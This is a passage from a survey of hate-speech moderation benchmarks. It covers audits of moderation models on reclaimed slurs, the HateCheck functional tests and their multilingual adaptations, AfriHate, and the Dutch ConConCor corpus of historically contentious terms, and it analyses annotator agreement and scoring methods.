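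Chance and Chang divide the audit into five layers. The policy layer examines each system's rules on reclaimed language, and the decision layer compares each system's answers with the annotators' majority vote. The reasoning layer analyses the explanations that some models write. The disparity layer compares the three slurs, and the steering layer tests whether a more detailed prompt changes the answers.

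At the policy layer, LlamaGuard 3 was clearly inconsistent with its own definition of hate, which is content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Reclaimed use between members of a group shouldn't meet that definition, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates. It also put reclaimed and derogatory posts in largely the same hazard categories, nearly always hate.

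The models' agreement with the majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, never rose above 0.30 for the three slurs combined. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, for which only Llama 3.1 had a positive kappa (0.04). Moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

WildGuard had the worst result, with an F1 of zero for reclaimed use, because it labelled every reclaimed post a harmful request. Its accuracy of 0.37 implies that it let through roughly a dozen posts, all of which the annotators had labelled derogatory. But its developers built WildGuard mainly to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. A free-standing post isn't a request, and "harmful request" doesn't mean "derogatory use of a slur", so the zero is partly a result of treating the two labels as equivalent. Chance and Chang say it doesn't show WildGuard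 failing at its intended job. It is still a good reason not to use WildGuard to moderate social media posts, the sort of reuse that prompted the audit.

### How much a low kappa proves

The audit's reference label comes from the first question in IYKYK, which annotators answer on the assumption that the author is in-group. Chance and Chang merged "pride" and "insular" into "reclaimed", and counted "neither" as "derogatory". This creates two difficulties, in addition to the low agreement among annotators.

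"Neither" covers more than derogatory use. A post about cigarettes is not reclaiming anything, so an annotator could reasonably choose "neither", which the audit would count as a vote for "derogatory". A model that correctly classified the post as harmless could then lose a point.

A use can also be both reclaimed and derogatory, but the audit forces the models to choose one. The annotation instructions allow for both, since they state that members of a group can say derogatory things to each other. For the n-word, 439 of the 600 answers to the first question were "reclaimed", and 276 of the 600 answers to the second were "derogatory". The same person must therefore have given both answers about the same post in at least 115 of the 600 cases, or about one in five.

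The low agreement makes the majority vote itself unreliable. One way to estimate the problem is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how closely the average ratings of two similar panels would correlate. For k annotators with agreement alpha, the prediction is:

k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

With the merged "reclaimed" label, this gives about 0.71 for the nine b-word annotators and 0.39 for the six f-word annotators. For the n-word, where alpha is slightly negative, the expected correlation between the first panel's average ratings and a second panel's is zero. These are rough estimates from 100 posts per slur, and they assume that annotators are interchangeable. A panel of six can also split three to three, and the tie-breaking rule then decides the label.

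The labels are thus most reliable for the b-word, then the f-word, then the n-word, the same order as the models' scores. Chance and Chang suggest that Black users' language may be the hardest for moderation systems to interpret. That may be true, but the kappa values are weak evidence for it, because even a Black reader from the same networks would probably score close to zero against the n-word labels.

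The flagging rates are better evidence because they depend less on the vote. When annotators assumed that a Black person had written a post containing the n-word, 76% of their answers were against reporting it. A system that flags nearly all such posts conflicts with most of those answers, however one counts the votes on each post.

### What definitions in the prompt changed

The audit's basic prompt asked for a label without defining the terms. The longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group. The annotators had made that assumption throughout, so the basic prompt gave the models a different task from the annotators'. When a model improved with the longer prompt, the improvement may have come from the definitions or from the information about the author.

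F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. For every slur, most of Gemma 2's changed answers were corrections. Most of the changes in Llama 3.1 and WildLlama were mistakes.

The models' written explanations changed more consistently. Without definitions, some pointed to emojis or hashtags in the post. With definitions, the explanations used much the same words for all three slurs, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, even became the most characteristic word in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how the models justified their answers more than how they reached them. But word counts can't show how a model decides, and a model that applied a definition well would probably repeat its words too.

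ShieldGemma was instead given the added policy sentence about reclaimed language, which raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly by lowering violation scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts. On average, scores fell more for reclaimed posts (0.13) than for derogatory ones (0.06), but the gap was smaller for the n-word (0.15 and 0.13) and reversed for the b-word (0.02 and 0.05). The mix of slurs probably explains part of the overall difference, because scores fell sharply for n-word posts under either label and annotators saw more reclaimed use in those posts.

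An F1 of 0.64 isn't impressive here anyway, since a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an F1 of 0.74.

A fairer test would measure whether ShieldGemma became better at ranking derogatory posts above reclaimed ones, whatever the threshold. A classifier's ranking can be much better than its results at a fixed threshold suggest. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful texts in one dataset at its fixed threshold. Yet Perspective would score a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time.

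### Newer models

By the time Chance and Chang's audit appeared, much stronger successors had replaced the models it tested. The closest tests of newer models use different data.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026. They gave each model the benchmark's definitions as a policy. Of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a tracked group, such as Black people, Muslims or women, the models wrongly labelled 41%, 49% and 55% as hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* had found false positive rates of 41% to 77% on HateXplain in 2024, but its method differed too much for a direct comparison.

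Badhe and Tiwari then had a stronger model analyze the errors on 480 labelled posts and write roughly ten more rules. The moderation model applied the rules for exceptions before the rules for violations. Gemini's false alarms fell from 56 of the 137 posts to 23 with its best set of rules. The rules also helped the other two models, which had not been used to develop them.

This partly answers Chance and Chang's claim that text in a prompt can't supply the judgement these cases need. Rules drawn from actual mistakes do more than general definitions, which may do little. But the improvement was uneven. One set of rules left Gemini's false alarms unchanged at 61% of 23 posts mentioning Black people. On a second dataset, overall accuracy improved but false alarms rose from 2 to 5 of 27 posts. The rules also teach a model to agree with a particular set of reference labels, so they can't be better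 than those labels.

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, to define queer slang. They discarded hostile and ambiguous examples because their source, Urban Dictionary, doesn't reliably identify who wrote an entry. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes the cases that IYKYK was built to study. To recognise whether a particular writer has reclaimed a slang term, a model needs to know more than what the term means.

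### Scoring against a spread of answers

A majority vote discards much of the variation in annotators' answers. Benchmarks can instead keep every answer and score detectors against the full distribution of answers. IYKYK already does this in its comparison with Perspective, by comparing each score with the share of annotators who would report the post.

The most developed version comes from a series of shared tasks called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of scoring, one based on how well a system predicts the share of annotators who will choose each label, and the other on how well it predicts each annotator's answer.

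Suppose four of six annotators call one post reclaimed and all six say the same of another. The majority label is identical. A detector that predicts a 65% share for both posts would be right twice under majority voting. Scoring against the spread separates the two cases by adding up the differences for both possible answers, which is called the Manhattan distance:

First post: |0.67 − 0.65| + |0.33 − 0.35| = 0.04

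Second post: |1 − 0.65| + |0 − 0.35| = 0.70

Zero is a perfect score. Earlier editions of the task used cross-entropy, a common machine-learning measure in which lower is better, but it can score an imperfect prediction better than a perfect one. A perfect prediction for an evenly split post has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while predicting only 60% for a unanimous post gives 0.51.

This approach preserves information a moderator could use. For example, a platform might send a post to a human if three in six members would report it, but not if only one in six would. Services could also set different thresholds without collecting new labels. IYKYK's interviews support the basic idea, since the trans interviewee who did not reclaim the f-word held a valid view that other annotators should not outvote.

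A panel of six gives a very rough picture of a community. If one member changes their answer, the share calling a post reclaimed moves by 17 percentage points. If exactly half of a community would call a post reclaimed, a random panel of six would split evenly only 31% of the time. A detector could therefore predict the community's view perfectly and still lose points because of who was on the panel.

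The spread of answers also includes careless and mistaken ones. On the n-word, where agreement about reclamation was no better than chance, a program could score well by predicting 73% "reclaimed" for every post, regardless of its text. Any score for predicting the spread therefore needs to be compared with the score from a constant guess like this.

In the 2025 shared task, the best systems did only modestly better than constant guesses on the dataset most like IYKYK, which asked crowd workers whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. The best system had an average distance of 0.42, against 0.52 for a program that always predicted the most common spread of answers. When predicting individual answers, the best system was wrong 29% of the time, against 32% for a constant guess. The task did not include hate speech that year, so these results don't show whether reclaimed slurs would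 be easier or harder to predict.

The results also don't show whether a system could predict the views of an annotator it had not seen before, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The winning team found that a person's earlier answers improved predictions a great deal, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. Another team's predictions did improve with information about nationality and ethnicity. The winning team's result fits IYKYK, where people who shared an identity often gave different answers.

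Platforms also have reason to use a single label under a written policy, because they must either leave a post up or take it down, and users who appeal need a rule they can understand. But where annotators agree no more often than chance would predict, as in the n-word part of IYKYK, choosing the majority answer adds very little.

One way to separate disagreement from error is to ask annotators for their reasons. In another dataset from the shared task, four annotators explained each of their labels, then judged whether every label and explanation was valid. In IYKYK, this would probably expose a mistaken vote on a cigarette post while preserving the disagreement over who may reclaim the f-word, but it would cost far more per post. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the paper on the previous edition, said that how best to evaluate systems when people often disagree needed further thought. Two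 years later, Leonardelli and colleagues said much the same about ratings on a scale.

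## HateCheck: written test sentences and their versions in other languages

The annotators of IYKYK often disagreed because real posts can be read in more than one way. *HateCheck* avoids this by using sentences written for the benchmark, each meant to have one clear label. It is a set of functional tests, which software engineers use to check what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at how it works inside. Each test covers one ability and contains between 30 and 189 short sentences that all have the same correct label.

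Many of the tests contrast with one another. In the table, "[GROUP]" stands for the name of a group and "[SLUR]" for a slur.

| Ability | Hateful sentence | Harmless contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a slur from its homonym | "You are just a [SLUR] to me." | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." |
| Telling an attack from a quotation | "[GROUP] are scum." | "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful." |
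| Understanding negation | "[GROUP] lives do not matter." | "No [GROUP] deserves to die." |
| Telling people from things | "All [GROUP] like them are vile." | "All cocktails like these are vile." |

A detector that reacts to single words, such as "scum" or "vile", will tend to get one column right and the other wrong.

### How the team chose the tests

The team listed 59 candidate abilities to test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was that moderation systems label posts as hate speech when they quote hate in order to condemn it. One interviewee pointed out that people phrase threats as general statements ("We should get rid of [GROUP]") to stay within the law, and the team made this a test too.

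The final benchmark has 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. The team left out tests that depend on an image or the rest of a conversation. It also left out humour, because the interviewees and the literature disagreed on when a joke is hateful. Leaving these out makes the labels reliable, but it also excludes most of the cases that divided IYKYK's annotators.

HateCheck defines hate speech fairly narrowly, as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. It therefore labels "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful.

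### From one template to seven sentences

Most of the sentences come from templates, such as "I really can't stand [GROUP] like you." The team filled each [GROUP] template with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A separate test covers abuse aimed at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower."

Other templates have a gap for a slur, which the team filled with the two or three slurs for each group that Hatebase users had logged most often. The team also asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the sentences used reclaimed slurs realistically, and the acquaintances approved every use.

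The team generated 3,495 sentences from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, with an agreement of 0.93 (Fleiss' kappa). At least four of the five chose the team's intended label for all but 22 of the 3,901 sentences. The team removed those 22 and every other sentence made from the same templates, to keep the number of sentences equal across groups. Of the remaining 3,728 sentences, 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful.

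The seven versions of a template differ only in the name of the group, so a detector that treats them differently must be reacting to the name. Wang and Song measured this with 421 such templates, 325 of them hateful. For example, Hy4 Preview flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, which it described as "personal dislike toward a specific individual".

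The excess error for women is a model's error on the sentence about women minus its average error on the other six groups, averaged over all the hateful templates. If a model misses only the sentence about women, the difference for that template is 1 − 0 = 1. If it also misses the one about immigrants, the difference is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The excess error was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash.

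Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess error for women fell only to 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The definition also lists national origin but doesn't mention immigrants. Hy4 applied this literally and missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had flagged before.

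### Failures in 2020 and since

The HateCheck team tested four detectors in December 2020 and January 2021. Perspective API was the most accurate, at 77%. Two BERT models scored 63% and 60%, below the 69% that flagging every sentence as hateful would have scored. SiftNinja, a commercial service, scored only 33% because it missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

The first BERT model was trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. Its macro F1 was 0.71 on held-out tweets from the same collection, but this score did not show its specific weaknesses. On HateCheck, it made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on matching sentences about the other groups.

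The next table shows how often that BERT model, Perspective, and two language models from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* wrongly flagged harmless sentences. The results for the two language models are averages over prompts with different definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless sentences that... | BERT, 2020 | Perspective API, 2020 | Llama 3, 2025 | Flan-T5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
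| quote hate to condemn it | 73% | 84% | 94% | 85% |
| refer to hate to condemn it | 71% | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| reclaim a slur | 60% | 72% | 71% | 48% |
| negate a hateful statement | 87% | 96% | 37% | 22% |
| use a homonym of a slur | 33% | 37% | 26% | 37% |

The language models were much better at negation, but not at recognising counter-speech. Neither model was among the best available in 2025, so stronger models would probably have done better than the table shows.

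By September 2026 most of the gap had closed, and all four models that Wang and Song tested scored above 0.95. Even MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged only 16% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Some models still wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs. Of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash flagged, 8 contained reclaimed slurs.

Some of the remaining errors come from differences in how hate speech is defined. All four models' answers differed from HateCheck's labels for 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse that did not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck does not count such abuse as hate speech, but a moderator might well want to remove it.

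The high scores warrant caution for two reasons. Wang and Song tested only models from Chinese companies, and HateCheck's sentences and labels have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Rewriting the tests for other languages

Translating HateCheck is harder than translating ordinary text because each new sentence must still test the same ability. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), one native-speaking expert in each of ten languages adapted the English sentences. For *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), which provides versions for Singapore, bilingual translators corrected machine translations for Malay and Tamil and the existing Mandarin version. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for four more Southeast Asian languages.

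| Version | Languages | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual HateCheck | Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish | 36,582 |
| SGHateCheck | Malay, Mandarin, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Tamil | 21,152, of which native speakers checked about half |
| SEAHateCheck | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | More than 13,000 after checking |

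Grammar was one obstacle to translating the templates. An English template needs only one form of a group's name, but in German the form changes with gender, number and case. "The Jew" is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence and "den Juden" as its object, so the German templates needed a separate gap for each form.

Swear words were also hard to translate. Malay has no direct equivalent of "fuck", so "You should f\*ck off forever" became "Kau boleh pergi mampus selamanya", roughly "die forever", which is arguably harsher than the original. The translators accepted a machine translation for 454 of the 671 Malay templates, wrote 209 themselves and dropped 8.

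The groups had to change as well. The Hindi version includes lower-caste people and people from north-eastern India, and the Spanish and Portuguese versions include Indigenous people. The Singapore versions add Chinese, Malay and Indian people, four religions and older people. For SEAHateCheck, local experts consulted each country's laws, so it has sentences about people with HIV for the Philippines and Vietnam but not for Thailand or Indonesia. Choosing groups this way is practical, but it can miss groups that the law doesn't protect.

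All three translated versions left out the tests that matter most for derogatory terms, those for slur homonyms and reclaimed slurs. Röttger and colleagues explain that these have no direct equivalents in most of their ten languages. But speakers of those languages may still reclaim slurs. MultiPRIDE contains hundreds of reclaimed uses in Italian and Spanish, and an expert could have written new test sentences from examples like those.

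A separate Hindi version, *HateCheckHIn* (2022), combines 28 tests from HateCheck with six new ones for multilingual text. Every model it evaluated did very badly on the new tests.

The teams also handled disputed labels differently. In Multilingual HateCheck, three native speakers checked every sentence against written guidelines. At least two of the three disagreed with the expert's label for 0.7% of the Italian sentences and 21% of the French ones. The experts attributed these disagreements mainly to annotators misapplying the guidelines, and the team kept all the sentences. The SEAHateCheck team kept only sentences on which all three native speakers agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier.

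### Scores outside English

Röttger and colleagues tested a multilingual model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. On the written tests, its macro F1 ranged from 0.58 in Hindi to 0.72 in Mandarin. In Spanish, it scored 0.70, down from 0.85 on held-out tweets. The model flagged 60% of the positive Hindi statements about protected groups and 19% of the Italian ones. Comparisons between languages are approximate because the sentences are not literal translations of each other.

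SEAHateCheck includes results for somewhat newer models. Among models used without extra training, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had the highest F1 in all four languages: 0.89 in Indonesian, 0.88 in Vietnamese, 0.83 in Tagalog and 0.80 in Thai. DeepSeek scored between 0.66 and 0.77. After the team trained Gemma, an open model from Google, on labelled hate speech data, it slightly outscored o3 in Vietnamese (0.89) and Thai (0.82). Overall, the models again scored lowest on counter-speech and negation.

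SEAHateCheck also used a language model to write 19,802 longer and more colloquial sentences. o3's F1 was 3 to 8 percentage points lower on these, so the templates could make detection look too easy. But when native speakers checked 400 of the new sentences, only 72% met all the quality criteria, so faulty sentences and labels may explain part of the drop.

### AfriHate: collected posts in 15 African languages

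*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) uses real tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. It covers Algerian Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, isiXhosa, Yorùbá and isiZulu.

The team searched mostly by keyword. Some keywords came from native speakers and existing lexicons, and followers of social media influencers submitted others through an anonymous form. In a trial, most of the Hausa tweets the keywords found were harmless, partly because some words mean different things in different places. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

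The team asked annotators in eight of the languages to pick out tweets that were likely to be hostile before the main labelling began, which raised the share of hostile tweets in the collection.

The annotators were trained native speakers, between 3 and 11 for each language. Three or four of them labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided. Agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The measure is a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at one in three when there are three labels. A value of 0.46 therefore corresponds to raw agreement of about 64%:

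1/3 + 0.46 × 2/3 = 0.64

The best detector was AfroXLMR-76L, a BERT-type model for African languages, which the team trained on all 15 languages together. Its average macro F1 was 0.78, but scores ranged from 0.63 for one of the Arabic dialects to 0.91 for Swahili. GPT-4o scored about 0.62 without examples in the prompt and 0.71 with 20. It did better than the trained model in languages with few hateful tweets to learn from. In Yorùbá, GPT-4o's F1 for the "hateful" label was 0.53, compared with 0.12 for the trained model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

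AfriHate and HateCheck also differ on what counts as hate. AfriHate includes attacks on people for their politics, which make up about three-quarters of its hateful tweets in Tigrinya. Under HateCheck's definition, an attack on a party's supporters is not hate speech unless it also targets a protected group.

Templates can show that replacing "trans people" with "women" changed a detector's answer. AfriHate's tweets contain words and meanings that an outside researcher would not have thought to test, such as the southern use of "aboki". But if a detector misclassifies one of those tweets, it is hard to tell whether the problem was the dialect, the topic or the label.

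### What passing a test shows

A failed test is good evidence of a weakness because the sentences are simple. A detector that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful will probably make similar mistakes with real posts. Passing shows only that the detector handled these particular sentences.

A detector that never flags anything passes every test with harmless sentences, so those results mean little without the results for hateful ones. In the trials by Ng and colleagues for Singapore, Llama 2 correctly labelled as harmless 99% of the Tamil sentences that quote hate to condemn it, but it didn't flag a single hateful Tamil sentence.

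HateCheck's mix of sentences also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector flags 95% of hateful sentences and 5% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.98 on HateCheck, where more than two-thirds of the sentences are hateful, but 0.16 with the same error rates on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful.

The error rates may also be higher on real posts. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and usually contain one kind of expression, whereas a real post may combine slang, sarcasm and a misspelt slur. The HateCheck team recommends using the tests to supplement evaluation on real posts. HateDay compares HateCheck scores with results on random tweets, and Hatevolution compares model rankings on HateCheck with rankings on dated posts.

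### Uses that no test covers

The HateCheck team wrote the English sentences in three weeks in late 2020, in contemporary English. The closest they come to historical language is "I had this queer feeling we were being watched", which uses an older sense of "queer". That sentence belongs to the homonym test, which the three later multilingual versions dropped. Several kinds of cultural and historical use have no test in HateCheck or in those versions:

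- Words that were once ordinary names for a group and are now offensive. A detector would need to know when someone wrote the text.
- Old titles, laws and newspaper reports, which a museum or archive may need to keep unchanged even if the wording is derogatory.
- Reclaimed slurs in languages other than English.
- Words whose meaning depends on the region, like "aboki".
- Posts that mix languages. The makers of SEAHateCheck note that this is a common way to evade moderation in Southeast Asia, and they plan to add tests for it.
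- Slurs and coded expressions that appeared after the team wrote the sentences.
- Uses that depend on who is speaking, on an earlier message or on an image.
- Abuse that targets two identities at once. One of the people interviewed for HateCheck, a Black woman, described receiving abuse that was both racist and sexist.

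## The Contentious Terms in Context Corpus: Dutch newspapers from 1890 to 1941

The Contentious Terms in Context Corpus (ConConCor) is a benchmark for words that were once ordinary names for a group and are now offensive. HateCheck has no test for such words. *Capturing Contentiousness* (Brate, Nesterov and colleagues, 2021) presents the corpus, which is drawn from Dutch newspapers printed between 1890 and 1941. Each of the 2,715 samples is a short passage with one highlighted word, and annotators judged whether the word was contentious in that context.

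The team wanted to help heritage institutions find contentious terms, because staff can't read entire collections. The digital collection of the National Library of the Netherlands alone has more than 120 million pages.

### Search words from a museum guide

The search words come from *Words Matter*, a guide for museum staff that later also contributed to the multilingual DE-BIAS vocabulary. In it, Schoonderwoerd, Modest and colleagues (2018) explain each word's history, why it may be sensitive and what to write instead. They warn readers not to treat the guide as a simple list of good and bad words, and they expect to revise it.

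Brate and colleagues took 91 single Dutch words from the guide. The guide describes 76 of them as contentious in at least some contexts and recommends 13 as alternatives, while the other two can be either. The alternatives were useful because a detector has to tell "muzelman", an outdated word for a Muslim, from "moslim", the current one. The team left out phrases such as "kleine mensen" ("small people"), so the corpus can't be used to test whether a detector finds them.

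### Searching text full of scanning errors

The team searched the OCR text of newspaper articles and excluded advertisements and family notices. OCR errors cause problems for this kind of search.

First, a search misses any word the software has misread. Bailey's *Are Searches in OCR-generated Archives Trustworthy?* summarises a test of leading newspaper databases that found an average error rate of 18% for single words in body text. At that rate, a search for the exact spelling would miss almost one in five occurrences. The rate for these Dutch newspapers may differ.

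The second problem is false matches. An online copy of the corpus, *contentious contexts*, includes a market notice in which "Inuit" appears next to garbled words for vegetables and potatoes. The newspaper almost certainly printed "fruit". Three of the seven annotators called the text illegible, three answered "not contentious" and one answered "contentious".

Another sample describes a Chinese household in which the lawful wife is the "Groote Marron" and the others are "little ladies". "Marron" can mean a person who escaped from slavery, but here it is apparently a misreading of "Mevrouw" ("lady"). Four annotators answered "I don't know", two "contentious" and one "not contentious". The team discarded the "I don't know" answers in its analysis, so this sample counts as a contentious use of "marron" by two votes to one.

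To limit such errors, the team made badly garbled passages less likely to be selected. It first divided the passages by search word, decade and the newspaper's area of circulation, so that the most common words and best-preserved decades would not dominate the sample. Within each division, each passage's chance of selection was proportional to the estimated probability of its text, which the team calculated from trigrams (sequences of three consecutive items). Badly garbled text has a low estimated probability because it contains many trigrams that rarely occur elsewhere.

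Unusual language is also improbable, so the weighting probably reduced the number of passages with dialect, rare spellings or inventive insults too. The archive itself contains more of these passages and more OCR errors, so detectors' scores on the corpus probably overestimate how well they would perform on unfiltered newspaper text.

### The question and the annotators

Six colleagues first tried the task on 40 samples, with either three or five sentences of text, and found that five sentences worked best. According to the documentation in Cultural AI Lab's *Contentious Contexts Corpus*, the team then reworded the answer "contentious" in the instructions as "contentious according to current standards" and told annotators to choose it even if a word seemed only slightly contentious.

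The annotation instructions defined a word as contentious if it was potentially offensive, derogatory, hurtful or otherwise inappropriate. They suggested that annotators consider whether they would use the word in a similar sentence, and whether they would be surprised if someone else did. This is mostly a descriptive task in Röttger and colleagues' terms, because annotators give their own view.

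Expert volunteers from a Dutch humanities research institute first labelled 150 samples in three batches, with six or seven people per batch, which produced 1,000 annotations. The team then paid 416 Dutch-speaking crowd workers to label 50 samples each, which added 20,800 annotations. Five of each worker's samples were control items on which the experts had all agreed. Most samples in the corpus have at least seven annotations.

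Cultural AI's data page for the corpus, *ConConCor*, lists the crowd workers' age, sex, nationality, country of birth and first language, but not their ethnicity. The team collected no personal details from the experts. So unlike IYKYK, the corpus can't show how members of the groups described would judge the words.

### Agreement, and what filtering does to it

| Annotations included | Krippendorff's alpha |
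|---|---|
| All four answers, median of all batches | 0.31 |
| Only "contentious" and "not contentious", median | 0.39 |
| The three expert batches | 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 |
| Without 30 crowd workers who missed three or more control items, median | 0.41 |
| Without 83 crowd workers who agreed least with the others, median | 0.50 |

An alpha of 0.39 is low, but annotators still agreed on most samples. If a quarter of all answers were "contentious", this alpha would mean that two annotators gave the same answer about 77% of the time. In over 40% of samples, more than 80% of the crowd workers who labelled the sample agreed. The experts reached that level of agreement in just over half of their samples.

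The experts may have agreed more because they knew more about the subject, or because they had similar training and worked for the same organisation. They also labelled different samples from the crowd, apart from five control items. Between 93% and 95% of the crowd agreed with the experts on three of these items, and 56% did on a fourth. Only 40% did on the fifth, even though the experts had been unanimous.

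This makes the control items a doubtful test of an annotator's care. They are also unbalanced, because the experts judged three of the five words contentious and two not contentious. A worker who always answered "not contentious" would miss three and be excluded, while one who always answered "contentious" would miss only two and be kept.

The other filter removes people whose answers differ from everyone else's, so it is bound to raise alpha. Suppose seven of ten annotators mark a word as offensive in the same passages and not in the others, while the other three never mark it as offensive. If the researchers drop the three, alpha rises to 1, but they learn nothing new about the word. The three may have been careless, or they may have held a minority view that the corpus was supposed to record.

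Filtering can also change the labels. Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026), in *LLMs as Annotators*, applied both filters before they tested language models on the corpus. The word "barbaren" ("barbarians") is labelled contentious in 7 of 22 samples in the original data and in 9 of 22 in theirs.

Some filtering is sensible, since paid workers may click at random. Brate and colleagues mention two other possible signs of poor work: how long a worker took and the worker's reported knowledge of Dutch. These are better grounds for removing a worker because they don't depend on the worker's opinion of the words.

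### How much depends on the passage

In one of the passages with "barbarians", a rich Chinese man living among "barbarians", meaning people who aren't Chinese, wants a wife from his own people. All seven annotators judged the word contentious. In another, a socialist writer promises to take revenge with the spiritual sword of propaganda instead of the weapons of "barbarians", and all eight annotators judged the word not contentious.

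Brate and colleagues explain the difference by what the word refers to. In the first passage it describes actual people as uncivilised, and in the second it is a metaphor for a brutal enemy. The rest of the first passage may also have influenced the annotators, because it calls the man's own people a "stam" ("tribe"), which is itself one of the search words.

The majority label was "contentious" in every sample for 6 of the 91 words and in no sample for 11. For 52 words, it changed from one sample to another. The remaining 22 fit none of these patterns, presumably because some of their samples had no majority or were illegible. In addition, 220 annotators labelled at least one word contentious in one sample and not contentious in another.

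The team also found 461 words that tend to appear near contentious uses, including the Dutch for "slave", "white" and "Suriname", a former Dutch colony. Another 98 tend to appear near uses that are not contentious, such as the words for "meeting", "chairman" and "army". Since up to one unrelated word in 20 would pass the team's statistical test by chance, some of these associations are probably accidental. The word "six", which is on the first list, may be one example.

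### Class balance and the first classifier

Brate and colleagues removed the control items and the "I don't know" and "illegible" answers, which left 2,688 samples with a majority label or a tie.

| Majority label | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contentious | 493 | 18.3% |
| Not contentious | 2,068 | 76.9% |
| No majority | 127 | 4.7% |

The paper gives the second share as 79.6%, which can't be right because the three shares would then total more than 102%. The mistake may have affected the search for context words, since the paper describes using 79.6% as the threshold for a word that tends to appear near harmless uses. That threshold is too high, so the true number of such words is probably above 98.

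These shares depend on which words were sampled, so they don't estimate how often Dutch newspapers used contentious language. In the version of the corpus that Zhao and colleagues used, eight words, including "historisch" ("historical"), "achtergrond" ("background") and "moslim", account for 848 of the 2,090 samples. Annotators found only about 32 of those 848 contentious. With fewer samples of these words, the share of contentious samples would be much higher.

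The imbalance also affects scoring. Brate and colleagues trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict how each annotator usually labelled each word. Its inputs were the annotator's identity and the word's embedding, a list of 100 numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. The inputs did not include the passage, so the classifier could not have told the two "barbarians" passages apart. The baseline used only the annotator's identity and always predicted that person's most frequent answer.

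| | Baseline | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70–0.73 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.54–0.55 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Precision | 0.58–0.60 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Recall | 0.12–0.13 | 0.76–0.78 |

The baseline does slightly better on accuracy and much worse on balanced accuracy. To see why, consider 1,000 combinations of a word and an annotator. At the rate in the team's data, the annotator usually finds the word contentious in 307 of them. The baseline flags about 38 of those 307 and wrongly flags about 24 of the other 693. It is right 707 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.71, mainly because most of the correct answers are "not contentious". Its balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, is much lower:

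(38/307 + 669/693) / 2 = 0.54

Balanced accuracy is the better measure here, since a detector that finds one contentious word in eight is of little use to an archive.

The classifier's figures are inconsistent. If its recall and balanced accuracy are both about 0.77, it must also classify about 77% of the non-contentious words correctly. Its accuracy would then be about 0.77 whatever the mix of labels, not the reported 0.70. The team may have calculated some of the measures on data with a different mix of labels.

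It is also unclear whether the test words appeared in the classifier's training data. If they did, the classifier could simply have learned each word's usual label. The experiment shows that a word's identity helps to predict the label, but the published scores do not reliably measure how much.

### Language models compared with a list of words

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, on the 2,090 filtered samples. They gave the models either the original annotation instructions or a one-sentence question asking whether the word was potentially offensive, derogatory or hurtful by current standards. The table shows results for the English versions that also required the model to give a reason. The percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

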